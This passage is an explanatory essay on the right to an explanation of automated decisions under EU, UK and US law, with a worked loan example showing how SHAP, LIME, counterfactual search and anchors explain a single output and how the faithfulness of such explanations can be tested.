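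A Vienna court now had to specify what D&B must disclose, so it appointed an expert. He listed the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data are treated the same. So that CK could check this information, he also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

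The judges had a particular reason to want a check, because D&B had apparently explained a different assessment to CK from the one used to refuse her the phone contract. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, while the profile used for the contract treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU first compared the different language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require "useful" information, the Romanian "relevant" information, and the Spanish and Polish "significant" information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both.

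The Court then said that, where a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of the information is to let the person express her view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons behind it. Drawing on Recital 71, it concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her. This is much closer to the position of Selbst and Powles than to that of Wachter and colleagues, although the right comes from Article 15 and not from Article 22.

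The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. The word "actually" means that the explanation is legally required to be faithful to the process used. The Court applied this requirement to CK's two conflicting profiles. If the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, D&B must explain both the discrepancy and how it reached the result that the phone company used.

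Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible explanation. A controller also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is complicated. The expert's list therefore can't serve as the whole explanation, though the judgment leaves room for a national court to order disclosure of some of it as a supplement. The lender in the loan example could easily put its three-input formula on a second page, and an ombudsman might well want it.

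The Court suggested that a controller could meet the standard by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in a later paper with Chris Russell. But the Court did not say which change the controller should describe, so the lender could still choose the advice about earning more.

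Two other parts of the judgment help the applicant more. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the controller used, so the lender has to mention missed payments somewhere in the explanation. She can also ask for the data themselves. The Court treated checking their accuracy as a separate right under the opening words of Article 15, and the GDPR entitles her to have errors corrected. She would do best to ask for the explanation together with a copy of every value the lender used.

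The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice did not adopt that test. D&B must describe its procedure truthfully, but CK may need an authority or a court to find out whether it has done so.

The explanation can also fall short of the reasons that courts expect from public authorities. CK might learn that her address lowered her score, and by how much, without learning why a scoring company may count addresses. But once she knows that her address counted, she can object to its use herself. She could also object if she learned that her sex had lowered her score. The expert gave sex as an example of the data involved, and EU law generally forbids businesses to use it against a customer.

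### Trade secrets

Austrian law at the time generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and the rule fixes the outcome in advance.

The Court said that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can justify withholding some details, but the person must still receive some explanation.

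This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it, which is an improvement on CK's experience. But it works only for people who are already in a dispute, and it depends on officials who can understand a scoring model. It may also be slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Federal Administrative Court and the EU Court of Justice's ruling.

The judgment also does not settle who will argue her side about a document she is not allowed to see. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets a court limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Judges who hear disputes about explanations could sensibly adopt the same rule.

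### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right clearly covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds another right in Article 86. The European Commission publishes the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Most of the article is one long sentence, and nearly every phrase limits or extends the right.

The right covers only decisions "taken by the deployer", and the deployer owes the explanation. In the loan example, the deployer is the lender, even if it bought the model from a software company. CK's case would be harder because the phone company took the decision but D&B ran the scoring system, and it is doubtful whether a company "uses" an AI system when it merely buys a score. If it doesn't, nobody would owe CK an explanation under Article 86. A court could avoid that result with reasoning like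 that in SCHUFA.

The right applies only if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. The article's main contribution is that it omits the word "solely", so people keep the right even when a human reviewer takes a real part in the decision. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so the right may not apply if the system played a minor part.

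The system must be listed as "high-risk" in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, grade students, assess claims for public benefits or help to decide asylum and visa applications. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity.

As under the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. It must also affect people in a way "that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On that wording, the applicant does not have to prove harm to get an explanation, which is sensible because she may need the explanation to prove it.

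The deployer then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things, the first of which is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The lender might write, "Our model estimated your chance of repayment at 55%. We refuse applications below 60% unless an employee finds a reason to make an exception, and ours did not." The applicant can then tell that the score practically decided the matter, and that she should also ask what the employee looked at.

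The explanation must also cover "the main elements of the decision taken". Because this phrase refers to the decision rather than the AI system's output, the explanation should include whatever humans added, such as a reviewer's own grounds for refusing. Neither the article nor the Act's definitions section specifies what counts as an element, so judges may well turn to the case law on the duty to give reasons.

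The right in Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception, as it might for police work. It also applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. A solely automated refusal therefore falls under the GDPR, and the Consumer Credit Directive also provides its own right to an explanation for consumer loans. Article 86 should matter most to people outside those rules, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a software ranking.

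### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act days before most of it was due to apply. The new Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no special date, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, which remains the default date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) makes the general point that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates.

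A lender still has a good argument against an applicant who relies on Article 86 today. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is among the postponed provisions, so the lender can claim that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk yet. The applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which was not postponed.

The other argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, when a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the date Chapter III starts to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, takes this to be the new date, which for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. Read literally, the provision exempts every Annex III system now in use, because all of them entered service before that date, so Article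 86 would be in force but would not apply to any system.

Judges might avoid that result, because the preamble of the AI Omnibus justifies the exemption by the time providers need and the burden of new requirements and certification, and a deployer can explain a decision without redesigning anything. But Article 111 refers to "this Regulation", not to certain duties in it, so the lender would have the easier case. Until a court rules on this, an applicant should rely on the GDPR wherever she can. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

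### The first cases on Article 86

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 of the AI Act in two disputes, but neither is likely to settle much about how the article applies. In case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025).

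The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions. The Bulgarian court asks whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether lawyers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company runs such a system. It also asks whether a customer who gets a clear explanation only after the company has sued him should still have to pay part of the legal costs. Calculating phone bills is not among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The same court sent further questions in a second case between the same parties, but the Court of Justice rejected them in December 2025 because they came with too little information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

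In Case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers, an expert used software to prepare his report. The software apparently simulates road accidents, judging by MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). One of the Bulgarian court's ten questions is whether Article 86 requires the expert to give a full account of the algorithm. EU Law Radar argues that either answer would cause problems. Courts could hardly use proprietary software if a full account were required, because no vendor would agree to the disclosure. Otherwise, the software licence would determine how much anyone can explain. The court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet.

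EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, treated both cases as undecided in May 2026 and thought neither could yet succeed on Article 86.

### What consumer groups and businesses want

Consumer groups want the Commission to fill the gaps with guidelines. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations, argues that the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer thinks it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to have to say why within a short, fixed time. People could then take what they learn to the authority that enforces the AI Act.

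BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act itself, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. That is a lot to fit in one letter. The applicant with a namesake's missed payment on her file doesn't need a page about validation, which might make the line she does need harder to find. A separate description of the system, available on request, would work better. The demand that refusals to explain should come with reasons is more persuasive, since CK spent years fighting a company that said little more than "trade secret".

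Businesses object mainly on grounds of secrecy and cost. D&B and SCHUFA both defended their scoring methods as trade secrets, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that defence for SCHUFA's formula in 2014, under pre-GDPR law. Explanations can reveal a simple formula. The lender's formula in the loan example contains only four numbers, so four applicants with different enough circumstances could work out all of them by comparing letters that give their inputs and exact probabilities. Commercial models with hundreds of inputs are much harder to reconstruct, and rounding the figures makes it harder still. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not require a controller to publish its formula, secrecy is now a weak ground for refusing to tell a person which of her data counted against her.

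Legislators have been more receptive to the complaint about cost. The AI Omnibus describes complying with the AI Act as more burdensome than expected. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR. The proposed Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would still have the right to contest these decisions.

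Another part of the same proposal, which may matter more for explanations, would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Because the Court of Justice placed the right to an explanation inside the right of access, a lender might try to refuse an explanation to an applicant who is preparing a lawsuit. That ought to fail, because the Court called contesting the decision a main purpose of the information, but it could delay her. The proposal is not yet law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament and Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments after the AI Omnibus took effect. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security company usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

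### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions more than the Commission proposes to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with new Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means without relying on one of the old exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful" human involvement, so a reviewer who merely signs it should not change its status.

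The organisation must still give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention and allow her to contest the result. The new articles require "information" rather than an explanation, but the UK's Article 15 still entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. British judges may take account of EU rulings made since Brexit, including Dun & Bradstreet, but need not follow them. A person refused a loan in the UK could therefore cite that ruling, and the lender could ask the court to read Article 15 more narrowly.

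## How explanations of a single output are computed

European law requires a lender to explain how it used an applicant's data, but leaves the lender to work out how. Anyone can do this on paper for the three-input loan formula. Many commercial models, however, combine hundreds of inputs through thousands of small decision trees, too many to trace by hand for even one applicant. Researchers have therefore developed methods that repeatedly run a finished model on altered inputs and summarise how the output changes. The results are post hoc explanations, because a separate method produces them after the model has produced its output. They can misdescribe a complicated model, but for the refused loan we can check them against the formula.

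### Shapley values

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs to show how much each one raised or lowered it. The best-known method is based on a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among partners who contribute unequally. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised this approach for machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP, in which the inputs take the place of the partners.

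The method needs the model, the applicant's values and a baseline, meaning an applicant or group to compare her with. The software starts with the baseline's values, replaces them one at a time with hers, and notes how far the output moves at each step. The order of the replacements can affect the answer, so the software goes through every possible order and takes the average. For an input i, the formula is:

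φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 45,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.30 and, to the nearest whole number, has no missed payments. That person scores 1.1 and our applicant scores 0.2, which leaves a difference of −0.9 to divide. Because the score is a plain sum, the order makes no difference, and each input's share is its weight times the gap between the two people:

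- income: 0.04 × (50 − 45) = +0.2
- debt ratio: −3 × (0.40 − 0.30) = −0.3
- missed payments: −0.8 × (1 − 0) = −0.8

The order does matter if the lender is explaining the probability, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is not linear. Changing the missed payments first lowers the probability by 17.6 percentage points. The drop is 16.3 points if the software has already changed the income, 19.0 if it has changed the debt ratio, and 18.1 if it has changed both. Averaged over all six orders, the missed payments account for −17.8 points, the debt ratio for −6.6 and income for +4.3. Together they lower the probability from the average applicant's 75% to her 55%.

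The shares always add up to the whole difference, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. Shapley proved that only his rule has these two properties along with two other plausible ones, which is a large part of its appeal. The number of combinations to run doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to more than a million for 20, so for models with many inputs the software samples some of the orders or uses shortcuts designed for one type of model.

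### The choice of baseline

Shapley's proof doesn't determine which baseline to use. The lender could compare the applicant with the average person it approves, who earns 75,000 euros, or with people who barely qualified for a loan. The table gives all three comparisons, with brackets showing each baseline's income in thousands of euros, debt ratio and missed payments.

| Input | Average applicant (45, 0.30, 0) | Average approved applicant (75, 0.25, 0) | Applicants just above the threshold (35, 0.38, 0) |
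|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Debt ratio | −0.3 | −0.45 | −0.06 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | −0.9 | −2.25 | −0.26 |

The arithmetic is correct in every column, but the comparison with the average approved applicant makes income the main reason for the refusal and the false record the second. A letter based on this comparison would list income as the woman's biggest problem, even though she earns more than most applicants.

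The last column seems the most useful for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. She needs to know what separated her from an approval, and a comparison with people who barely passed shows that better than one with people who passed easily. Without the missed payment, she would have scored comfortably above those who barely passed. The lender's letter should name whichever baseline it uses, because "your income lowered your score" has no definite meaning until she knows whose income the lender compared with hers.

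### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. The idea is to fit a simple model to the complicated one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Generate a few thousand imaginary applicants by randomly altering the real one's values.
2. Run the lender's model on each of them and store the output.
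3. Give each imaginary applicant an importance that shrinks with distance from the real one.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the stored outputs.
5. Report the weights in that formula.

In symbols, the software chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, x′ is an imaginary applicant, π(x′) is that applicant's importance, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g.

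For the refused loan, with a narrow neighbourhood, the weights are about +1 percentage point for each extra 1,000 euros of income, −7 points for each 0.10 added to the debt ratio and −19 points for each missed payment. These weights are slopes, so they don't depend on a comparison with another applicant. But to rank the factors, the lender has to make a similar choice, because it must decide how many euros of income to compare with one missed payment. A missed payment has a much larger effect than 1,000 euros of income, but an effect of about the same size as 20,000 euros.

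The reported effect of income also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood extends to incomes of 120,000 euros, it includes applicants with the same debts and missed payment whose probability is already 95%. Another 1,000 euros adds less than 0.2 points for them, so this effect shrinks. Because the imaginary applicants are generated at random, two runs on the same woman can produce slightly different numbers.

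LIME can reveal odd behaviour in a model. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns from it that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Most people would expect the opposite, so she has reason to suspect a fault in the model, but this alone doesn't show that the decision to refuse her was wrong.

### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell published a search method in 2017 for the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice later suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. It looks for altered values x′ that bring the model's output f(x′) close to a target y′ while staying as close as possible to the person's real values x. The software minimises

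λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ, the importance of reaching the target, until the output is near enough. The distance d adds up the changes in all the inputs. It first divides each change by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the input typically varies between people, so that euros and ratios become comparable.

Our applicant's score is 0.2, and she needs a score just above 0.405 to be approved. She could reach it with an income of about 55,200 euros, with a debt ratio of 0.33, or with both an income of 52,500 euros and a debt ratio of 0.36. Removing the missed payment would raise her score to 1.0. To choose between these changes, suppose the typical variation is 15,000 euros for income and 0.10 for the debt ratio. Changing only her income then has a distance of about 0.35, and changing only her debt ratio has a distance of about 0.7.

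If most applicants have no missed payments, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero, and the software can't divide by it. If the lender uses 1 instead, a search that allows fractions would report that she needed 0.74 missed payments, which is impossible. If the lender restricts the search to whole numbers, removing the missed payment has a distance of 1, which is further than either of the other changes, so the software returns the advice to earn more.

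So a reasonable version of the method leaves out the one fact she would dispute. Wachter and her co-authors meant counterfactuals to help people contest decisions, but, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, they didn't show how to adapt the search to that purpose. They also recommended giving people several counterfactuals, which would help a good deal. A lender using three inputs can list the change in each that would have led to an approval, but a lender using 300 has to choose which changes to list. Searching for the smallest change is a poor way to find errors, since a wrong entry can be wrong by any amount.

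### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME in 2018 with anchors. An anchor is a rule made up of conditions, and nearly everyone who meets them gets the same decision, whatever their other values. The software starts with no conditions and tries adding one at a time. To test each candidate rule, it generates imaginary applicants who satisfy the rule, runs the model on them and calculates the rule's precision, which is the share who get the same decision as the real applicant. It keeps the few most precise rules and extends them until one reaches a required precision, often 95%. If several do, it picks the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most people.

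One anchor for the refused loan is "income of 50,000 euros or less, debt ratio of 0.40 or more, and at least one missed payment". Its precision is 100%, because nobody who meets all three conditions can score above 0.2. An anchor resembles a reason in Schauer's sense more than the other outputs do, because it describes a group of people whom the lender treats alike.

The method can still go badly wrong for her. Suppose the model refuses 96 in 100 applicants with an income of 50,000 euros or less and a debt ratio of 0.40 or more, whether or not they have missed payments. Those two conditions are precise enough without the missed payment and cover more people, so the software leaves it out. Our applicant's true record meets both conditions but is among the 4 in 100 that the model would approve, and the anchor doesn't show this.

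### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that lenders and courts shouldn't need any of these methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Contrary to common belief, she also finds that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes on tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files, once analysts prepare the data carefully.

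Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 facts, but Rudin and her colleagues found that a three-line rule based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well. She also warns of a problem very similar to the one with the refused loan. Staff can mistype one of the many inputs to such a tool, and the mistake is hard to notice when nobody can see how the tool combines them.

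The law may sometimes require a readable model. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, sort the explanations that European law can require of private firms into four levels: the main inputs, all the inputs, how the inputs combined in one decision, and the whole model. Readable models provide all four directly, although one with hundreds of inputs may need a training method that sets most of the weights to zero. For black boxes, measures of each input's importance can supply the main inputs, and LIME gives some insight into how they combined. Bibal and colleagues conclude that only a readable model can meet a requirement to explain the whole model. Their example is a rule that lets financial regulators demand information about an investment firm's trading algorithms.

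Rudin's argument seems strong for consumer loans, where the inputs are few and each has an ordinary meaning. It is weaker for systems that process photographs or free text, where a single raw input means little on its own. A readable formula also still leaves a choice of baseline. The loan formula added 2.0 for income and subtracted 1.2 for the debt ratio and 0.8 for the missed payment. Debt now looks like the main reason, because reading the formula this way compares the applicant with someone who has no debts.

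### From attributions to American denial letters

American lenders have been turning scores into written reasons for about 50 years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to entitle refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. It binds private lenders directly, unlike the American case law on agencies. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer credit, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" would be unlawful in the United States.

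Congress wanted these notices to help people contest decisions and improve their chances next time. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes a Senate report from the time that expected applicants to improve their credit or, if the lender had acted on misinformation, "to rectify the mistake".

*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the regulator, the CFPB, describes two ways to select the reasons. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. For a model that adds up points, this is the same arithmetic as a Shapley value. The two averages are the first and last baselines in the table, and both put the missed payment first.

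The average approved applicant is not one of the two official baselines. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but a lender that named income as the main reason for this refusal would struggle to show that its results were. With three inputs the harm is limited, because the missed payment would still be listed. But the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and lenders generally give no more than four. In a model with hundreds of inputs, a different baseline could move a false record from first place to fifth, which would leave it out of the letter. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but whether a factor counts as principal depends on the baseline.

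To write the letter, the lender's software sorts the factors by points lost and looks up each one's reason code, a number that stands for a stock phrase. Several related inputs, such as the number of missed payments and the time since the last one, may share a code. The CFPB's sample notice, Form C-1, includes a checklist of such phrases. Compared with the average applicant, our borrower lost points on the missed payment and the debt ratio, so an American lender could send her "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income" from that checklist.

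This is better than nothing, and she might well wonder which obligations the lender means, but the letter gives no creditor, date, figures or threshold. The CFPB doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and accepts "length of residence" as a sufficient reason. She has to get the rest through another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires the lender to tell her that it used a credit report. She can then obtain the report, find the entry and dispute it. Together the two laws could work quite well for her, if she follows up on the report and the error is in it.

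The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the "key factors" that lowered it. That list doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because it explains the score and not the lender's decision. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice duties extend to employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports.

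The commentary also covers decisions made partly by people. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from what the employee reviewed. If an American reviewer refused our applicant even after the correction raised her probability of repayment to 0.73, he would have to give his own reasons.

### Whether the American guidance still stands

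Lenders that adopted machine learning wondered how these rules applied to models they couldn't fully explain. The CFPB answered in the 2022 circular that the duty is the same for every technology. A lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding the model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders using post hoc methods, which only approximate a model, must be able to validate the approximation, and it doubted that this was always possible.

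The CFPB's 2023 circular on vague phrases says a lender can't tick the nearest item on the sample form if it isn't the real reason. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the kind of shop. The circular cites a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused CompuCredit of reducing credit limits partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

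Neither circular is in force now. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated April 2026). The withdrawal may not be permanent, since the agency's review of its guidance was to continue (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025).

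The duty to give reasons survives the withdrawal of the two CFPB circulars because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The 2023 circular stated that such circulars impose no legal requirements on companies. The two mostly quoted the regulation and its commentary, including the rule that reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders and courts have lost the regulator's worked examples and its footnote on validation. A borrower could still make the same arguments, but after the withdrawal she probably can't count on the CFPB to make them for her.

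The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the test for policies that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives its effective date as 21 July. A second rule, in May, ended the collection of lenders' reasons for refusing small businesses. That rule concerns reports to the government, not letters to applicants. The CFPB's summary mentions no change to denial notices.

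In October two organisations sued over the April rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes challenges to all three changes. Denial notices are not part of the dispute, but the outcome will affect how useful they are to applicants. Under the amended regulation, an applicant who learns that the model counted her postcode against her, and that this mostly hurts Black applicants, would still have to show that the lender intended to discriminate.

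Colorado's approach would suit our applicant better. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A list of every input could be long and dull, but it doesn't depend on a baseline, a distance measure or a reason code, so it can't leave out a false entry.

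### What the methods leave out

All these methods describe how a model's output responds to its inputs, not what causes the outcome it predicts. The weight of −0.8 reflects that past borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often, but it doesn't show that missing a payment makes anyone default. Counterfactuals have the same limit. If the applicant borrows from her brother to pay off a credit card and his loan isn't recorded, her debt ratio falls to 0.33 and the lender approves her, even though she owes as much as before and her chance of repaying might not have changed.

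The methods also treat the threshold as fixed. At a cutoff of 0.50 the lender would have approved her despite the false record, yet no attribution lists the cutoff as a reason. A lender that gains g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default makes money on average when p is above l/(g + l), so it can justify a threshold of 0.60 if a default costs one and a half times what a repaid loan earns. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an ethical one, since it determines how many people the decision maker will wrongly turn away. In their example, a school uses software to detect cheating, and a student could object that the school accepts too high a risk of false accusations. To argue that, the student would need the school's grounds for its threshold, which she can't get by running the software on altered inputs.

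Courts look for legal grounds and answers to arguments in the reasons for a decision. Bibal and colleagues point out that machine learning models are not designed to work directly with either.

Finally, no method can account for facts that the model never received. Our applicant may have paid her rent on time for ten years, but the formula does not use rent payments. It also does not use the date of birth on the creditor's record, which would show that the missed payment belongs to someone else. Shapley's rule would give both facts a share of zero.

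## Whether the explanation reports what drove the decision

An applicant usually can't tell when the reason in a lender's letter is untrue, though she can tell when the letter arrives too late or she can't understand it. If the letter cites her length of employment, which the lender's model never used, nothing in it would show her the error.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

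Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need them. Even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because they would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. So a lender can't show that its letters are faithful by asking customers whether the letters were helpful.

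*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence, and incomplete if it omits one that did. The letter about employment is both unsound and incomplete. A letter that mentioned only the debt ratio would just be incomplete, but the omission would be harder to catch because the ratio is correct and the model did use it.

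### Testing an explanation

The most direct test is to change the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the output moves. There are two common versions. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's support for its decision falls when the tester removes the named inputs. Sufficiency measures how much support remains when the tester keeps only those inputs and removes the rest. A loan model needs a value for every input, so "removing" one means replacing it, for instance with the average applicant's value. For the refused loan, that gives these probabilities of repayment:

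| Reason named in the letter | Only that input replaced | All other inputs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 73% (approve) | 57% (refuse) |
| Debt ratio | 62% (approve) | 69% (approve) |
| Length of employment | 55% (refuse) | 75% (approve) |

The missed payment passes both tests, and length of employment fails both. The debt ratio passes the first test because an average ratio would have got her the loan. It fails the second because her ratio alone would not have led to a refusal.

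Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to explanations often being ambiguous. The explanation "your debt ratio" could mean that a normal ratio would have changed the decision, which is true here, or that her ratio was enough on its own to cause the rejection, which is false. If the lender writes out the full claim, others can test it.

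Replacing inputs one at a time has three limitations. If a model deducts the same points whether one or both of two records are bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged, so a tester would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Replacement can also create applicants unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's outputs for them may not be informative. Finally, a tester who changes only the inputs named in a decision letter can find that some had no effect, but will miss influential inputs that the letter omits. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) addresses this last problem for language models by comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts mentioned in its explanations.

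Testers can also add something to the input, check that it changes the decision, and see whether the explanation mentions it. They then know at least part of what drove the decision before they read the explanation, which they rarely do otherwise. But the test covers only the planted cause, which is often crude, so it may not show how often explanations omit ordinary factors such as a postcode.

Testers can check an explanation by giving it to someone and asking her to predict what the model will do with altered cases. She might predict well from common sense alone, so testers need to compare her predictions with those of people who haven't seen the explanation. A false explanation can also lead to good predictions. Suppose a model refuses people with heavy debts, and nearly everyone in one district has them. The explanation "we refuse people from that district" will be right about most residents,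 even if the model isn't given addresses. Only an unusual case, such as a resident without debts, would show that the explanation is false.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than its model will be faithful in every case, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, if possible for individual cases. Individual cases matter most to someone contesting a decision. A method that explains the decision correctly for 95 in 100 applicants is little help to the other five, who can't tell from their letters that their explanations are wrong.

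### Doubts about LIME and SHAP

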